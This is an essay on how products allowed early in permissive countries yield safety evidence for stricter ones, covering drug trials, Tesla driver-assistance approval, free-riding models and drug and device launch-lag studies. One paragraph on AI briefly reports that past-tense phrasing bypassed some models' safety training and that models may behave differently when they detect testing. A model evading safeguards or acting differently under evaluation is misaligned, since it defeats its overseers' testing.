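# Permissive jurisdictions as unintended sources of safety evidence for strict ones

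## How loose rules in one place can produce safety evidence for another

One country may let its residents take a new drug, ride in a driverless car or talk to a chatbot while another is still asking the maker for proof. People in the first country use the product, and some are harmed. Officials in the second country can watch and may obtain safety evidence at no risk to their own public, though usually nobody in the first country meant to supply it. The best-known case is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe around 1960 while the American regulator was still holding up its approval.

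A country or state is permissive about a product if it allows its use earlier or with fewer conditions than others do, and strict if it demands more proof or more conditions first. The same government can be permissive about cars and strict about medicines. When one party's choice produces knowledge that others can use without paying for it, economists call this an information spillover. A government that benefits from such knowledge without helping to pay for it is free riding, which economists have modelled at length.

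### What testing before release misses

The clearest numbers are for drugs, which companies test before sale on few people compared with those who will eventually take them. In *Postmarketing Surveillance Programs*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts the usual number at several hundred to several thousand. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, counted the people who had received each of 498 new medicines before the European Union approved it between 2011 and 2023. The median was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. The median for all new medicines fell from about 1,900 in 2011 and has mostly stayed below 900 since 2017.

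A trial of that size can miss rare harms. If a drug harms one user in *N*, the chance of no cases among *n* trial patients is (1 − 1/*N*)^*n*. A company needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a one-in-1,000 harm. With 1,787 patients the chance is 83%, and with 333 it is 28%. For a one-in-10,000 harm, the same two trials give 16% and 3%. Even one case is rarely enough to identify the harm, because a single liver failure among 1,787 sick people may look like bad luck. Once a million people take the drug, the one-in-10,000 harm produces about a hundred cases.

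Besides small size, the FDA's table of the limits of trials, in *Clinical Therapeutics and the Recognition of Drug-Induced Disease*, lists short duration, few children or elderly people, and a restriction to the use for which the company wants approval. Short trials miss harms that build up over years. For drugs that people will take long-term for conditions that do not threaten life, an international guideline from 1994 recommends that companies study at least 1,000 people, including 300 for six months and 100 for a year. Bouwman and colleagues found that 83 of 154 ordinary long-term medicines met the six-month standard, but only one of 101 orphan medicines did. The orphan figure probably overstates the problem, since the public assessment reports gave no six-month number for more than half of those drugs.

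The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap for AI systems, whose behaviour in tests before release poorly predicts their behaviour afterwards. In one experiment it cites, researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as the more reliable versions on standard tests. Testers also cannot anticipate every request users will make. Putting a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get around some models' safety training. A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, a complication that drug trials do not have.

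### Exposure, recording, transfer and use

For one country's accidents to improve another country's rules, four things have to happen in order. People use the product (exposure), someone records what happened (recording), the record reaches a regulator elsewhere (transfer), and that regulator acts on it (use). Any of these steps can fail, and if one does, the accidents don't improve the other country's rules.

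Exposure is the amount of real use in which harm could have appeared, such as patients treated, miles driven or conversations held, and it can be too small to be informative. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, reported in its June 2026 *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the company's driver-assistance software had covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without a relevant incident. Dutch traffic kills roughly five people per billion vehicle-kilometres, so we would expect about a tenth of a death from ordinary driving over that distance. The clean record is therefore not yet evidence about fatal crashes.

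People usually record harms and near misses in incident reports, which they send to an authority or a public database. The Congressional Research Service's *Drug Safety and Effectiveness* explains that American drug makers must report serious and unexpected reactions to the FDA, while doctors and patients may do so. Reports alone don't show how common a harm is, because that also depends on how many people use the product. The National Academies' *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) found that most American programmes that track medical devices had no reliable count of the devices in use. Without that count, a hundred reports about an implant could mean that it is dangerous or only that many people have it.

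Transfer works best where regulators have standing arrangements to share evidence. *Pharmacovigilance*, the European Medicines Agency's overview of drug-safety monitoring, describes how the agency tells the FDA about safety concerns and the regulatory action it expects to take. Much less of this sharing happens in AI. Bengio and colleagues note that much of what developers know about safety problems during a model's development and its performance on internal tests never leaves the company. Regulators abroad may therefore not know what to request.

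The strict regulator's use of foreign evidence is the step that people most often take for granted. A regulator may refuse the product, add a warning, withdraw it or, if the foreign record is good, approve it sooner. It may also decide that the foreign record does not apply, as RDW did with Tesla's software. *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands* describes the American and European versions as "NOT comparable". This is a question of transferability, the degree to which a result found in one place holds in another with different people, roads, rules or product versions. Setting a foreign result aside can be the right decision. It is also a mistake to assume that a strict regulator acted because of a foreign accident just because it acted afterwards, since it may have been about to act anyway.

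### Who has to prove what, and when

How much other countries can learn from a country depends a good deal on when that country requires proof. Under pre-market approval, a company may not sell a product until an authority has judged the evidence for it. The United States and the European Union both require this for new drugs. The FDA reviews data from progressively larger human trials. In the EU, the European Commission approves most new medicines on the EMA's advice.

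Type approval is the European form of pre-market approval for vehicles. A national authority examines a type of car or component and certifies that it meets the rules, and the other member states recognise the certificate. RDW, the Dutch authority, alone issues about 50,000 certificates a year. New kinds of technology can take a slower route, in which an approval holds in one country until the others agree. Tesla's driver-assistance system is on that route now, and the European Transport Safety Council expects member states to vote on it soon, possibly on 15 December (*Q&A*, 2026).

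The United States has no type approval for cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards, and each manufacturer declares that its own vehicles meet them, a system known as self-certification. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) states that the agency certifies no vehicles and that the law calls for manufacturers to use "reasonable care" in their declarations. Equipment that no standard covers needs no certificate. If it later proves to have a safety defect, the manufacturer must notify owners and provide a remedy, usually for free. A new feature can therefore reach American roads quickly, and much of the scrutiny comes afterwards, from crashes, complaints and recalls that foreign regulators can read about.

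For AI, most decisions about release still rest with the developer. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable before release. The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, bans a few uses outright and sets duties for others according to their risk. But for most uses it classes as high-risk, the maker assesses its own compliance, so even this stricter regime partly resembles the American rule for cars.

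A regulatory sandbox is a middle option between a ban and open sale. It is a supervised trial in which a firm tests a product on real users, often with some rules waived for a limited time. In *AI Doesn't Need One-Size-Fits-All Regulation* (2025), written for Project Syndicate and carried by Chicago Booth, the economist Raghuram Rajan accepts that sandboxes contain harm. But he argues that testing on a small, selected group cannot show how a product behaves when millions of people use it, or what happens when the "wrong" people take it up. Rajan was worried about lost benefits, but the same reasoning applies to harms, since unusual users are also the most likely to find them.

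No government comes out as the permissive one across the board.

| Product | United States | European Union | More permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | Pre-market approval by the FDA | Pre-market approval by the European Commission | United States in recent decades, by approving earlier; often Europe in the 1960s to 1980s |
| Medical devices | Pre-market approval for the riskiest; for many others, proof of "substantial equivalence" to an earlier device | Certification, by private bodies for riskier devices; tighter rules since 2021 | EU for many high-risk devices before 2021; less clear since |
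| Cars | Self-certification | Type approval | United States |
| AI | No general federal approval before release | Bans on some uses, duties by level of risk | United States |

In the drugs row, the two systems look the same on paper but differ in launch lag, the time between a product's first launch anywhere and its launch in a given country. Nomifensine, an antidepressant, went on sale in Germany in 1976 but not in the United States until July 1985, by which time an estimated ten million patients had taken it. Germany was therefore the permissive country for that drug, regardless of its written rules. For devices, the American route is itself partly loose. According to *Ensuring Patient Safety and Benefit in Use of Medical Devices*, evidence is thinner for devices that enter by "substantial equivalence" than for those that go through full approval, and even full approvals often rest on small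 trials of selected patients with short follow-up.

### Foreign data, foreign decisions and trials abroad

Discussions of learning from other countries tend to run together three practices that put different people at risk and yield different evidence.

Regulators routinely use data from other places while making their own decisions. The National Academies noted in 2007 that a company asking the FDA for permission to begin testing a drug on people must include the results of any human trials it has already begun outside the United States. Regulators also routinely receive reports of side effects from patients abroad.

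Reliance is a regulator's formal use of another regulator's assessment or decision in reaching its own. Great Britain's retained version of *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), the EU's vehicle approval law, has an article on recognising EU type approvals. Reliance saves staff and time, but the relying regulator also takes on the other's mistakes. It also need not involve any experience of the product in use. A regulator that adopts a decision made last month gets only the evidence from before release, with all the gaps described above.

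A company or public body can also commission a trial abroad, choosing the place, writing a protocol, paying for the work and asking participants for consent. This may produce much better evidence than ordinary sales do, because the trial can have a control group and someone records the outcomes. But the sponsor sought this evidence deliberately, so it is not a spillover to the sponsor. Unintended evidence comes from customers, most of whom do not think of themselves as taking part in a study.

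The most quoted remark on the subject defends a deliberate experiment. In 1932 the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to make ice for sale. Louis Brandeis, dissenting in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*, argued that a single state could "serve as a laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Oklahoma had regulated the ice trade for 17 years before passing the licensing law, and its legislature knew what problem it was trying to fix. It was also an experiment in strictness, since Oklahoma was apparently the first state to treat ice-making as a public utility. Other states were paying attention, and Arkansas passed a similar law in 1929. Bills to make ice a public utility also appeared in Kansas, Louisiana, Michigan, New York and Texas.

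A government that allows a product early is seldom running a laboratory in this sense. It may have no hypothesis, no plan to count the results, and no intention of experimenting. Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, find Brandeis too hopeful even about deliberate experiments. They point out that an experiment in one state may carry no risk for the others but may also bring them no benefit, because what works there may not suit a state with different needs. Brandeis also left out the temptation for each state to let another go first.

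## Economic models of waiting for a neighbour's experiment

An example with invented numbers shows how that temptation works and when it does damage. In each of two periods, two equal countries must decide whether to allow a new product. Each period of use gives a country a benefit of 10 if the product is safe and a loss of *L* if it is harmful, with injuries measured in the same units. The product has a 20% chance of being harmful. After one period of use in either country, both countries know whether it is.

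A country that launches immediately has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × *L* in the first period. By the second period it knows whether the product is safe, so it keeps a safe product and withdraws a harmful one, for an expected payoff of 0.8 × 10 = 8. A country that waits while its neighbour launches gets nothing in the first period and the same 8 in the second.

| Cost of harm (*L*) | Launcher gets | Waiter gets | Total if both launch | Total if one launches | What each government does if nobody pays it |
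|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 8 | 20 | 18 | Launches |
| 50 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 14 | Launches only if it expects the other to wait |
| 90 | −2 | 8 | −4 | 6 | Waits |

At *L* = 30 the product yields a net gain in the first period, so each country launches whatever the other does. At *L* = 50 the first period loses 2 on average, but the knowledge it produces is worth 8 to each country. A country with no neighbour would launch and get 6. With two countries, each would prefer the other to launch, because it would then get 8 without the loss. The combined payoff is 14 if one country launches, 12 if both do and 0 if neither does, so it is efficient for one to go first, and the countries disagree only about which one should.

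At *L* = 90, the launching country loses 2 even after counting what it learns, while the waiting country gains 8. Neither government will launch without payment, even though a launch would produce a joint gain of 6. Both countries would come out ahead if the waiting country paid the launching country between 2 and 8.

Both countries launch if *L* is below 40, and only one launches if *L* is between 40 and 80. Between 80 and 120, a launch would benefit the two countries together but not the one that launches, so neither does. Above 120, neither should launch. The range in which worthwhile launches don't happen widens with the number of countries that could learn from them. With ten countries, a single launch would benefit the group up to an *L* of 440, but a government acting alone would still launch only if *L* is below 80.

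Even where one launch would be worthwhile, equal countries may fail to agree on who makes it. At *L* = 50, if two countries each choose at random, each launches with a probability of 75% in equilibrium. The chance that both launch is 56%, that exactly one does is 38%, and that neither does is 6%. The average total is 12, no better than if the two had ignored each other. The chance that nobody launches rises to 21% with ten countries and approaches 25% with very many, because each is more willing to leave the launch to another country.

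### When the news does not arrive

It is generous to assume that the waiting country always learns the truth. If the truth reaches it only with probability *q*, waiting is worth 8*q*, because without news the country stays out, as launching blind at *L* = 50 loses 2 on average. Launching is still worth 6, because the launcher sees its own results, so waiting is better only if *q* exceeds 0.75.

A *q* of 0.75 is hard to reach. Even if recording, transfer and use each succeed nine times out of ten, independently of one another, *q* is only 0.73 and the country should launch for itself. A government that distrusts foreign data can therefore have good reason to collect its own. Its launch also increases the total value whenever *q* is below 0.75, because two launches are worth 12, while one launch and an unreliable report are worth 6 + 8*q*.

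At *L* = 90, the waiter gains 8*q* from a launch, so less reliable news lowers the most it would pay the launcher, who needs at least 2. If *q* is below 0.25, that maximum is less than 2, so no deal is possible, and a launch would leave the two worse off in total.

### Choosing an experiment the neighbour cannot use

Both countries in the example want the same product. In Callander and Harstad's 2015 model, governments want different things, and they choose both whether to experiment and what to try.

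In one model, two districts have preferred policies some distance apart on a line. One might want a more redistributive health reform and the other a more market-based one. Each picks a policy, then decides whether to pay for an experiment that may improve it. After seeing both results, each adopts one of the two policies. A successful experiment adds 1 to the policy's value for any district that uses it. A district loses value by using a policy away from its ideal, and the loss rises faster the further away the policy is.

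If the districts cared about each other, they would move their experiments closer together. A district adopts its neighbour's policy only when its own experiment has failed and the neighbour's has succeeded, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *p*) if each succeeds with probability *p*. Moving an experiment slightly away from a district's own ideal does that district very little harm, but considerably helps a neighbour that would otherwise adopt a policy far from its own ideal. When the loss from a policy is the square of its distance from a district's ideal, each district should move its experiment by a fraction *p*(1 − *p*), at most a quarter, of the gap between their ideals.

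Self-interested districts do not move their policies closer together, because a district gains nothing when its neighbour copies it. They may even move them further apart. Suppose a district's neighbour is already experimenting with a policy that would suit the district perfectly. The district's own experiment would then matter only if it succeeded and the neighbour's failed. If an experiment costs more than that small chance is worth, the district will free ride on its neighbour's. But if the neighbour's policy suits the district badly, its own success is valuable even when the neighbour also succeeds. Each district therefore has a reason to try a policy the other would not want to copy, so that the other keeps experimenting.

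The distortion can be large. In Callander and Harstad's numerical example, experiments succeed one time in three and cost 0.25. If the districts' ideals are 0.4 apart, the efficient policies under their equations are about 0.22 apart, but the districts choose policies about 0.63 apart. If the ideals are only 0.3 apart, the chosen policies are 0.83 apart. Both districts would gain by agreeing to stay at their ideals, but neither could then count on the other to experiment. When the ideals are less than 0.24 apart, distorting policy to keep the neighbour experimenting is no longer worthwhile, so one district experiments and the other free rides. The districts do best when their ideals are 0.5 apart, better than if they were identical, because neither then needs to distort its policy.

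In the next version of the model, a central government imposes one policy on both districts once the results are in. It picks the successful policy or, if the results tie, the one closer to the median voter. This is wasteful when both districts have working policies, since each would do better to keep its own. But the prospect of a single policy gives districts more reason to experiment, because one that sits out may have to adopt its neighbour's failed policy. A policy closer to the median voter is also more likely to be chosen, which can lead the districts to try more similar policies.

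This tournament works only under narrow conditions. If experiments succeed more than half the time, a district worries that the centre will throw away its success, so it tries less hard. In the numerical example, later harmonisation works better than leaving the districts alone only when their ideals are between 0.24 and 0.35 apart. With *n* districts, it can help only if the chance of success is below 1/*n*, which for the 27 members of the European Union means under 4%. Andrews (2015), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Callander's favourite real example is the Massachusetts health-insurance reform, which became a basis for the national Affordable Care Act. But the other states had never agreed to adopt the winning policy, so the threat that drives the model was at best implicit.

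Callander and Harstad also find that districts can be better off when a neighbour's success is somewhat hard to copy, because imperfect copying discourages free riding. It works better if a district must pay its neighbour when it adopts the neighbour's policy. With the right payment, the two can reach the efficient outcome without a central government.

These results apply only partly to product safety. Governments do not design drugs or cars, and a maker usually wants to sell the same product everywhere. Evidence can also become hard to reuse without anyone trying to discourage free riders. RDW set aside Tesla's American record, for example, and there is no sign that any government arranged the software differences. The model is more useful as a reminder that the number of experiments is a poor measure of what other governments can learn.

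### Neighbours, voters and central governments

*Risk Taking and Reelection* (Rose-Ackerman, 1980) examines the free-riding problem as it affects politicians who want to keep their jobs. A politician can lose an election over a failed experiment but can copy a neighbour's success, so local governments will experiment too little and may duplicate the experiments they do run. Rose-Ackerman thought national politicians could help by offering grants to local governments that search for new methods, or prizes for new ideas.

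Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, extended this by letting the regions react to each other. Two regions choose between a familiar policy and an uncertain one whose results in the two places are correlated. The more alike the regions are, the more each can learn from the other, and the more tempted each is to wait. He also found that greater enthusiasm in one region can reduce total testing, because the keen region becomes certain to go ahead and its neighbour then leaves the testing to it, when it might otherwise have tested too. This is a plausible account of what happens when one country becomes known for approving things early.

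In Strumpf's model, free riding can also push governments towards useful variety, because when there are several new policies to try, a region learns more by testing one that its neighbour has not chosen. When there is only one new policy and too few regions test it, he proposes a tax that a region pays to the other if it holds back while the other experiments. If the tax is large enough, both regions experiment and neither has to pay.

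Strumpf assumed that a central government must use the same policy everywhere. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, disagree, noting that a 2003 survey counted well over 100 local pilot schemes run by the British government in the previous five years. In their model, a country has three districts, and voters choose either three local governments or one central one. Local governments test too little. With the earlier example's numbers, a local government tests only if *L* is at most 80, although testing in one district would benefit the whole country for any *L* up to 160.

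A central government often errs in the other direction, by testing too much. A candidate for national office needs to win only two of the three districts, so they can promise to test a risky policy on the third for the benefit of the other two. Rival candidates then compete to do this, even when *L* is above 160 and nobody should test at all. Cai and Treisman call the people in the losing district guinea pigs. Centralising the decision therefore ends the free riding but may create a worse problem, in which a majority chooses who bears the risk. Cai and Treisman's result assumes that voters care only about their own district. This is probably too harsh a view of voters, but the result is a reasonable warning about any body that decides by majority where to run a trial.

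Other economists have studied waiting over longer periods using the bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A player chooses repeatedly between a machine with a known payout and one with an unknown payout. When several players face the same machines, each can learn from the others' results. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, found that players free ride on each other's tests, as expected, but also found an opposing force, which they called the encouragement effect. A player may test more today because good results will lead others to test tomorrow, and the player will learn from those tests too. A country that is first to allow a drug might similarly gain from the larger foreign records that follow.

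The strength of that effect depends on the details of the model. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) studies a version in which a good machine pays out at random moments, so players grow more pessimistic the longer nothing happens. In every equilibrium studied where players act only on their current beliefs, they test too little. If all players behave alike, adding more of them does not increase the total amount of testing. In some equilibria, players take turns testing and free riding. This arrangement is attractive for governments because it shares the burden over time, but each must believe that the other will take its turn.

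All these models assume that governments learn from their neighbours, which is hard to confirm. Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008), in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, compared two sets of hypothetical governments, one that learns from its neighbours and one that learns only from its own experience. The patterns of adoption were so similar that much of the accepted evidence for policies spreading could have come from governments acting independently. Gilardi (2010) thought their assessment of the evidence might be too pessimistic, but agreed that learning had been difficult to distinguish from competition and imitation. Imitation need not involve learning. Strumpf mentions that ten other states copied a 1931 California trade law word for word, including two serious typing errors. Studies of launch lag face the same difficulty in testing whether regulators learn from foreign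 use.

### Letting the keener country go first

If countries are identical, there is no basis for choosing which should go first. Real countries differ, and their differences can determine who goes first in a way that benefits everyone. Suppose a drug treats a disease that is much more common in one country, so that a safe drug is worth 20 per period there and 10 in the other. At *L* = 90, the high-need country expects −2 in the first period and 16 in the second, a total of 14. It launches without any payment, and the other country waits and gets 8, for a combined total of 22. If the low-need country had gone first, the combined total would have been only 14.

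A difference in attitudes to risk has the same effect. If one government counts the injuries as a loss of 60 and its neighbour counts them as a loss of 90, the first expects a gain of 4 from launching, so it launches and the neighbour again gains 8. By their own valuations, both are better off than if neither had launched. This mutual gain, which requires no coordination or generosity, is the best argument for letting countries set different rules.

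But the case weakens when the countries differ in ways that affect the results. Cai and Treisman allow for this by multiplying the value of a copied success by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how similar two places are. If that number is 0.6, the waiting country gets 4.8 instead of 8. At *L* = 90 it still gains from the information, since it would never have launched first. At *L* = 50 it would do better to launch and get 6. So the country with the greatest need is the right one to go first, but its patients may also be the least like everyone else's.

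Tolerance for risk raises a different problem because a government may not represent the people who bear the risk. If a ministry values the harm from injuries at 60 but residents would value it at 90, the residents lose 2 on average, and part of the world's gain comes from their loss. Whether they agreed to this matters for fairness as well as efficiency.

A government may also go first because it underestimates the risk. Suppose it believes that the chance of harm is 5% when it is really 20%. At *L* = 90 it expects to gain 5 in the first period alone, so it launches. Its true expected loss over the two periods is 2, while its neighbour's expected gain is 8. Together they are better off by 6 than if the government had understood the risk and waited. At *L* = 150 the same mistake also leads to a launch, but the launcher's expected loss is 14, the neighbour's expected gain is still 8, and together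 they are worse off by 6.

In most of the models, a government considers what it will learn before it decides to experiment. Governments that allow a product early usually do so for other reasons, such as benefits to patients, pressure from industry or the lack of a law that would let them refuse. They may therefore unintentionally supply far more evidence than the free-riding models predict, but nothing ensures that they supply it where it is worth the cost.

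### What uncontrolled differences can teach

The models also assume that someone can interpret the result of an experiment. The legal scholars Wiseman and Owen (2018) argue in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy* that the variation between American states seldom allows this. They say a policy experiment needs a hypothesis, a difference in policy that tests it, some control over other influences, collection and analysis of data, a written account, and repetition with adjustments. They accept what they call "tin-standard" experiments, with muddled hypotheses and uneven data, but much of what states do falls short even of that.

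One reason is that states differ in too many ways. If a state's programme departs from its neighbour's in four or five respects, nobody can tell which one mattered. Wiseman and Owen compare the states to a laboratory with fifty research animals, no two alike. Timing can also confuse the comparison, as when one state tries a land-use policy in a boom and another tries a variant in a recession. A state may also abandon its approach as soon as a neighbour's looks better, before anyone has enough data to know which works better. Researchers would normally deal with such problems by assigning policies at random, but federalism is meant to let states choose for themselves.

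The data are often poor as well. Officials who have fought for a policy already believe that it works, and measuring its effects takes money away from running it. Wiseman and Owen quote an analyst at the US Environmental Protection Agency who saw no career benefit in showing that the agency had predicted wrongly. A state also has little reason to collect more data than it needs, or to use the same definitions as other states. Free riding therefore affects the quality of the data as well as the decision to launch. In the worked example, *q* would depend on how much the launching country was willing to spend on information that mostly helps others.

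Wiseman and Owen would prefer a central body to design or coordinate the experiments. After the dust storms of the 1930s, the US Department of Agriculture built research stations in farming regions, tested ways of conserving soil and showed farmers the results. The programme has since produced hundreds of scientific papers. Wiseman and Owen do not claim that the federal government is always the best experimenter, and they chose their cases to show what it can do, so we can't infer from those cases how often it succeeds.

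How much this limits learning from other countries' products depends on the harm. Thalidomide caused a kind of birth defect that doctors rarely saw otherwise, so a cluster of cases was informative without a control group. If a driver-assistance system raises the crash rate by a tenth, the effect is much harder to detect, because crash rates already differ between places with roads, weather and driving habits. Uncontrolled foreign use is best at revealing large, unusual harms and poor at revealing modest increases in common ones, which may injure more people in total.

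An unreliable record can also be worse than none. Suppose that *L* = 90 and the waiting country trusts a record that sometimes wrongly clears a harmful product. If the record clears harmful products more than four times out of nine, the country would have done better never to launch. In the simple version of the example, missing news left the waiting country no better or worse off.

### Testing on a limited number of users

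A country can allow a limited release instead of launching to everyone or waiting. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles model this option in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). One developer has an AI system, and nobody is sure how much it will harm people other than its users, for example by spreading false information. In the first period, the developer can release it to a limited number of people. The chance of learning how harmful it is rises with the number of users, until enough people use it that learning is certain. In the second period, it is either released to everyone or withdrawn.

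Left alone, the developer tests on too many people and releases too readily because it ignores most of the harm to others. The usual economic remedy is to make it pay for that harm, which works if the developer and society agree about the risk. A more optimistic developer expects to pay little and goes ahead anyway, and limited liability adds to the problem by capping what it can lose. A tax set in advance could correct for the developer's optimism, but the regulator cannot observe how optimistic the developer is. If asked, developers would understate their optimism to lower the tax.

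Guerreiro and colleagues find that a two-stage rule does better. The regulator first decides whether the system is safe enough for full release or must be tested on a limited number of users. After the test, it approves the system or orders its withdrawal. In the model, this reaches the best possible outcome even when the developer's beliefs are hidden. The result assumes that the regulator knows the right size for the test, judges the results correctly and can withdraw a system that people have begun to use. They also quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that the only way to address AI's risks is "to ship product and learn". Their model supports learning from use, but with far fewer users at first than a developer would choose.

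Suppose that in the earlier example, with *L* = 90, testing on one tenth of a country's people is enough to reveal whether the product is harmful. The first-period loss then falls from 10 to 1, and the launcher gets 7, so it goes first without any payment. The waiting country still gets 8, so each country would rather wait, but the difference is only 1. The loss shrinks this much only if a tenth of the users can reveal the harm, and for rare injuries they often can't.

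Guerreiro and colleagues model a single country and note that harms which cross borders would call for cooperation. Benefits that cross borders matter too. In their formula, the best size for a test rises more than in proportion to the value of what is learned. If the chance of learning grows with the square root of the number of testers, doubling that value quadruples the best test size, up to the number that guarantees an answer. If two equal countries will both use the result, a regulator that counts only its own residents' benefit will therefore run a test much too small for the two countries together.

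## Statistical studies of drugs and medical devices launched abroad first

In the models above, a country gains by waiting because it can avoid products that have already harmed people elsewhere. If real regulators learn this way, drugs that reach a country late should do less harm there than drugs launched there first. Studies of adverse drug reactions in America find roughly this pattern, although learning from abroad is only one possible explanation. Medical devices long tended to reach Europe first, but the best evidence mostly suggests that permissive Europe learned from strict America rather than the reverse.

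### Drugs that reached the United States late

Grabowski and Wang (2008), in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, studied 293 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1992 and 2002. They counted the serious reactions that health professionals reported to the FDA in each drug's launch year and the next two years. Serious reactions were those that killed, disabled or hospitalised the patient, were life-threatening, or needed treatment to prevent permanent damage. The drugs averaged 60 reports a year, but the median was 19 because a few drew hundreds.

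Their model estimates how much each feature of a drug, including its sales, the illness it treats, the age and sex of typical patients, and how many months it had been on sale abroad, multiplies the number of reports. For a lag of *m* months, the estimated number of reports is proportional to (*m* + 1)^−0.13. A drug that arrives after 12 months abroad therefore has about 28% fewer serious reports than one launched first in the United States, with a margin of error from roughly 17% to 38%. Grabowski and Wang put the reduction at about 20 reports a year, but they used an approximation that slightly overstates it, and the formula gives 17. Reports of deaths fall by about a quarter.

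The formula also implies that the first months abroad matter most, with a 9% reduction after one month and only 41% after five years. Grabowski and Wang chose a formula with this shape because they expected diminishing returns, so the pattern is weak evidence that returns diminish.

Foreign experience offsets only part of the extra risk of new kinds of drugs. Other things being equal, drugs on the FDA's priority track drew 2.6 times as many serious reports as standard ones, and biological drugs drew 3.5 times as many as others. The length of the FDA's review made no clear difference. One plausible reason is that a longer review covers the same trial patients, while sales abroad add new ones.

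Mary Olson, an economist at Tulane University, had earlier found more serious reactions among drugs that the FDA reviewed faster. *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary from the US health agency AHRQ, describes a similar result from her later work. Grabowski and Wang think her early models were wrong partly because they left out foreign experience.

Olson (2013), in *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag*, then directly tested the effect of foreign experience on drug safety in the United States. She studied drugs the FDA approved from 1990 to 2004, of which 228 had gone on sale abroad first, 149 in the European Union and 79 elsewhere, including Japan. She counted serious reactions, hospitalisations and deaths over each drug's first two years on the American market. Americans had fewer reactions to drugs that had been on sale abroad longer. The estimated effect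 was larger when she measured lags in months instead of years, but she could do this only for a smaller group of recent drugs.

Olson also found, to her surprise, that drugs launched first in the United States had fewer serious reactions than drugs launched first abroad. If her model is multiplicative, like Grabowski and Wang's, the difference is about 40% for both novel and less novel drugs. The estimate is imprecise, since the data for novel drugs fit any reduction between 4% and 64%. Olson suggests that companies may bring their strongest applications to the United States first. Drugs launched first abroad would then start out riskier, and foreign experience would gradually offset the extra risk.

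In their earlier study, Grabowski and Wang tested only whether a drug had been launched abroad first, not how long before, and found no clear effect. Olson's results would explain this, because the two effects she found would partly cancel out in such a test. Her results also suggest that countries where products launch first may get a riskier set than countries that wait.

The United States deliberately gave up much of the evidence it had gained from earlier launches abroad. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the FDA, which in return promised to decide 90% of priority applications within six months and 90% of standard ones within twelve. According to figures cited in *PDUFA and Initial U.S. Drug Launches* (Olson 2009), first launches in the United States rose from 44 in 1982–1992 to 156 in 1993–2003, while those in the European Union fell from 260 to 151. Olson estimates that faster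 reviews alone made a first launch in the United States 14% more likely. For many drugs, the early evidence now came from American patients. The studies of drug reactions count only American patients, so they cannot show whether Europeans became safer as a result.

### Why late drugs might only look safer

Late drugs may differ from other drugs in ways unrelated to their foreign record. For example, companies launched more novel drugs than less novel ones first in America, and novel drugs draw more reports. Both studies adjust for novelty, the type of illness and the FDA's strongest warnings. Olson also ran a two-stage analysis, which first predicts each drug's launch lag, review time and place of first launch from other information. This can remove the bias only if something in that information affects when a company launches and is otherwise unrelated to how dangerous the drug is.

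Neither study includes drugs that never won American approval, because the FDA does not publish information about them. The studies therefore omit any drug that did so much harm abroad that its maker never applied to the FDA or the FDA refused it. Foreign evidence saves the most people in these cases, so the studies may understate its total value.

Doctors may also prescribe late drugs to fewer or healthier people. Grabowski and Wang allow for how much of each drug American pharmacies and hospitals bought each year. Their data on age and sex are cruder because they describe typical patients for a class of drugs, not the users of each drug. Olson relied on a national health survey, which she acknowledges may miss drugs for rare diseases. If experience abroad led doctors to avoid giving a drug to frail patients, the lower count would reflect real learning, but by doctors instead of the FDA.

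Doctors may simply report less, and this is harder to rule out. The FDA designed its reporting system to catch unexpected reactions and especially encourages reports of them. If foreign use has already revealed a side effect, it may be on the American label from the start, and a doctor who sees it has less reason to report it. Reports would then fall even if injuries did not. Both studies look only at a drug's first years on the market, when reporting is heaviest, but this does not solve the problem. Grabowski and Wang acknowledge that they do not know how much voluntary reporting affects their results, and say that only large trials comparing drugs directly could settle such questions.

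The drug company AstraZeneca partly funded their study, which they say they designed and interpreted independently. A company hoping for faster approval would not have wanted the result on launch lag. On balance, foreign use probably makes drugs launched late somewhat safer, but 28% could well be an overestimate for any one drug that reaches the market.

### Medical devices, where Europe usually went first

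In Europe, private firms called notified bodies certify high-risk devices. For many years they asked only whether a device was safe and worked as designed. The FDA also asks whether a device benefits patients, which often requires a large randomised trial, so companies usually launched in Europe first.

*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) covers 309 new cardiovascular, orthopaedic and neurological devices approved in Europe between 2005 and 2010. By January 2016, 27% of the 232 devices approved first in Europe had led to a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of the 77 approved first in the United States. After adjusting for time, medical field, regulatory route and company size, the rate of alerts and recalls was 2.9 times as high for the Europe-first devices (confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

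This is good evidence that Europeans took more risk, but it does not show that Americans learned from it. Of the 232 devices, 103 had no American approval. Some of their makers may never have applied, while others may have given up after trouble in Europe, in which case Americans benefited. The adjusted comparison has a separate term for devices approved only in Europe, so those devices probably do not explain the whole difference.

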